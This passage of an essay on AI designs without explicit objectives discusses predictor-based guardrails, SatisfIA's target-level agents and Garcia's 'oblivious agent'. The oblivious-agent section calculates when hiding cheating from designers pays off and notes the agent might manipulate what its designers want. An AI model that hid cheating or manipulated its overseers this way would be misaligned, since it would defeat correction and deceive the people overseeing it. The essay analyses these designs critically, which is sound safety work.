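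They also propose using the predictor as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the estimated risk of harm is too high. In the 2026 design, a guardrail on the predictor's own answers calculates how much releasing an answer would raise the log odds of harm. If releasing it would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log odds would rise by 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

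A guardrail has to be at least as capable as the powerful agent it checks, which would probably make it expensive, and a firm in a hurry could leave it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements. LawZero describes agentic extensions of the predictor as the direction of its current research, but the 2026 safety case doesn't cover them.

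### Agents that aim at a set amount

If people build agents anyway, they can at least change how those agents pursue a goal. The SatisfIA project studies agents that don't maximise any quantity in the world. Instead, a person chooses a quantity and a target level, and the agent acts so that the expected total of that quantity equals the target.

In the project's shopping example, an agent can stay at home, walk to a market, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time only two times in three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. If the target is five apples, the agent can't buy exactly five, but it can average five by walking there and buying two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack with probability 1/3, because 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 3 = 5.

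An agent with a target of "at least five" apples could still buy as many as possible, but SatisfIA's agent can't. The project proves that its agent can hit any average between the lowest and highest achievable if the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof also assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand, so it doesn't apply to a single network that learns how to decide.

Meeting a target only on average can be disastrous. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could do so by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's solution is to choose among the plans that meet the target using safety criteria, such as how much each plan changes the agent's surroundings. The agent has room to choose because many plans usually give the same average, whereas very few give the maximum.

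This design does get rid of the utility function, which is the project's aim. Always buying three apples misses the target, and so does always buying six, but a mixture of the two hits it. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally bad options can't be better than either. An agent that minimised the average squared distance from five would instead always buy six apples, for a penalty of 1, compared with 2 for the mixture.

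But the agent still has an objective function, because it ranks plans that hit the target above plans that miss it, and uses the safety criteria to rank the plans that hit it. People still choose which quantity to target (apples) and at what level (five).

### Agents that don't know their objective

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes to keep an agent ignorant of part of its own objective. His "oblivious agent" can use a hidden function to score possible results, but can't look inside it. It forgets the score once it has chosen an action, and can't delete anything else from its memory. Its full objective is

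*u* = *u*′ − *k*,

where *u*′ is the hidden score and *k* is a penalty for what the agent knows about the hidden function.

When the agent does something its designers dislike, they correct it, and the correction reveals something about the hidden function. The agent loses points for knowing about the function, so it has a reason to work out what its designers want and do that. Garcia argues that this works for any hidden function, and works better with more intelligent agents.

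Suppose the hidden score counts scanned parcels. Honest work earns 60 points. Scanning parcels twice earns 100 but always leads to a correction. If the correction deducts 50 points, cheating leaves the agent with 50, so it does better to be honest. It does better to cheat if the deduction is only 30, because it keeps 70.

But the designers may not catch it every time. If the agent can hide its cheating with probability *P*, cheating earns 100 − 50(1 − *P*) on average, which is more than 60 once *P* exceeds 0.2. Garcia replies that a large enough penalty deters any agent that isn't certain of success. This is correct, but the penalty must exceed 4,000 for an agent with a 99% chance of success, and 40,000 for one with a 99.9% chance. The designers would have to set the penalty without knowing how good the agent will become at deceiving them.

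Garcia also admits that the agent's best strategy might be to change what its designers want. He reports no experiments, because he thought in 2024 that no agent could yet model other minds well enough to test the idea.

An oblivious agent has more of an objective than an ordinary one, because it maximises the hidden score and also avoids learning about that score. Garcia's title is right that an agent need not know its purpose, but the agent still acts on that purpose.

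### What people still have to supply

A predictor comes closest to having no aims, since it can answer without trying to bring about any state of the world. It still depends on a ranking, because its training favours accurate predictors, and Scientist AI favours short theories. A theory's length depends on the language it is stated in, and Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question. As far as anyone knows, nothing matters to such a system, but that is also true of the route planner.

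Human values enter most obviously through the guardrail, which needs a description of the harm it should prevent. Bengio and colleagues call choosing that description a "normative decision" and think people should make it. The predictor can consider several readings of the description, so that the guardrail can block an answer that looks harmful under a plausible one, but it can't determine which harms ought to count. If the training data include someone's statement that torture is wrong, the system records only that the person said so, and its designers don't promise that it will discover the moral truth.

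People also choose what a predictor predicts and how to use its predictions. The American health algorithm had no preference about who received care, but its makers chose to have it predict medical bills, and the hospital used those predictions to decide who needed help.
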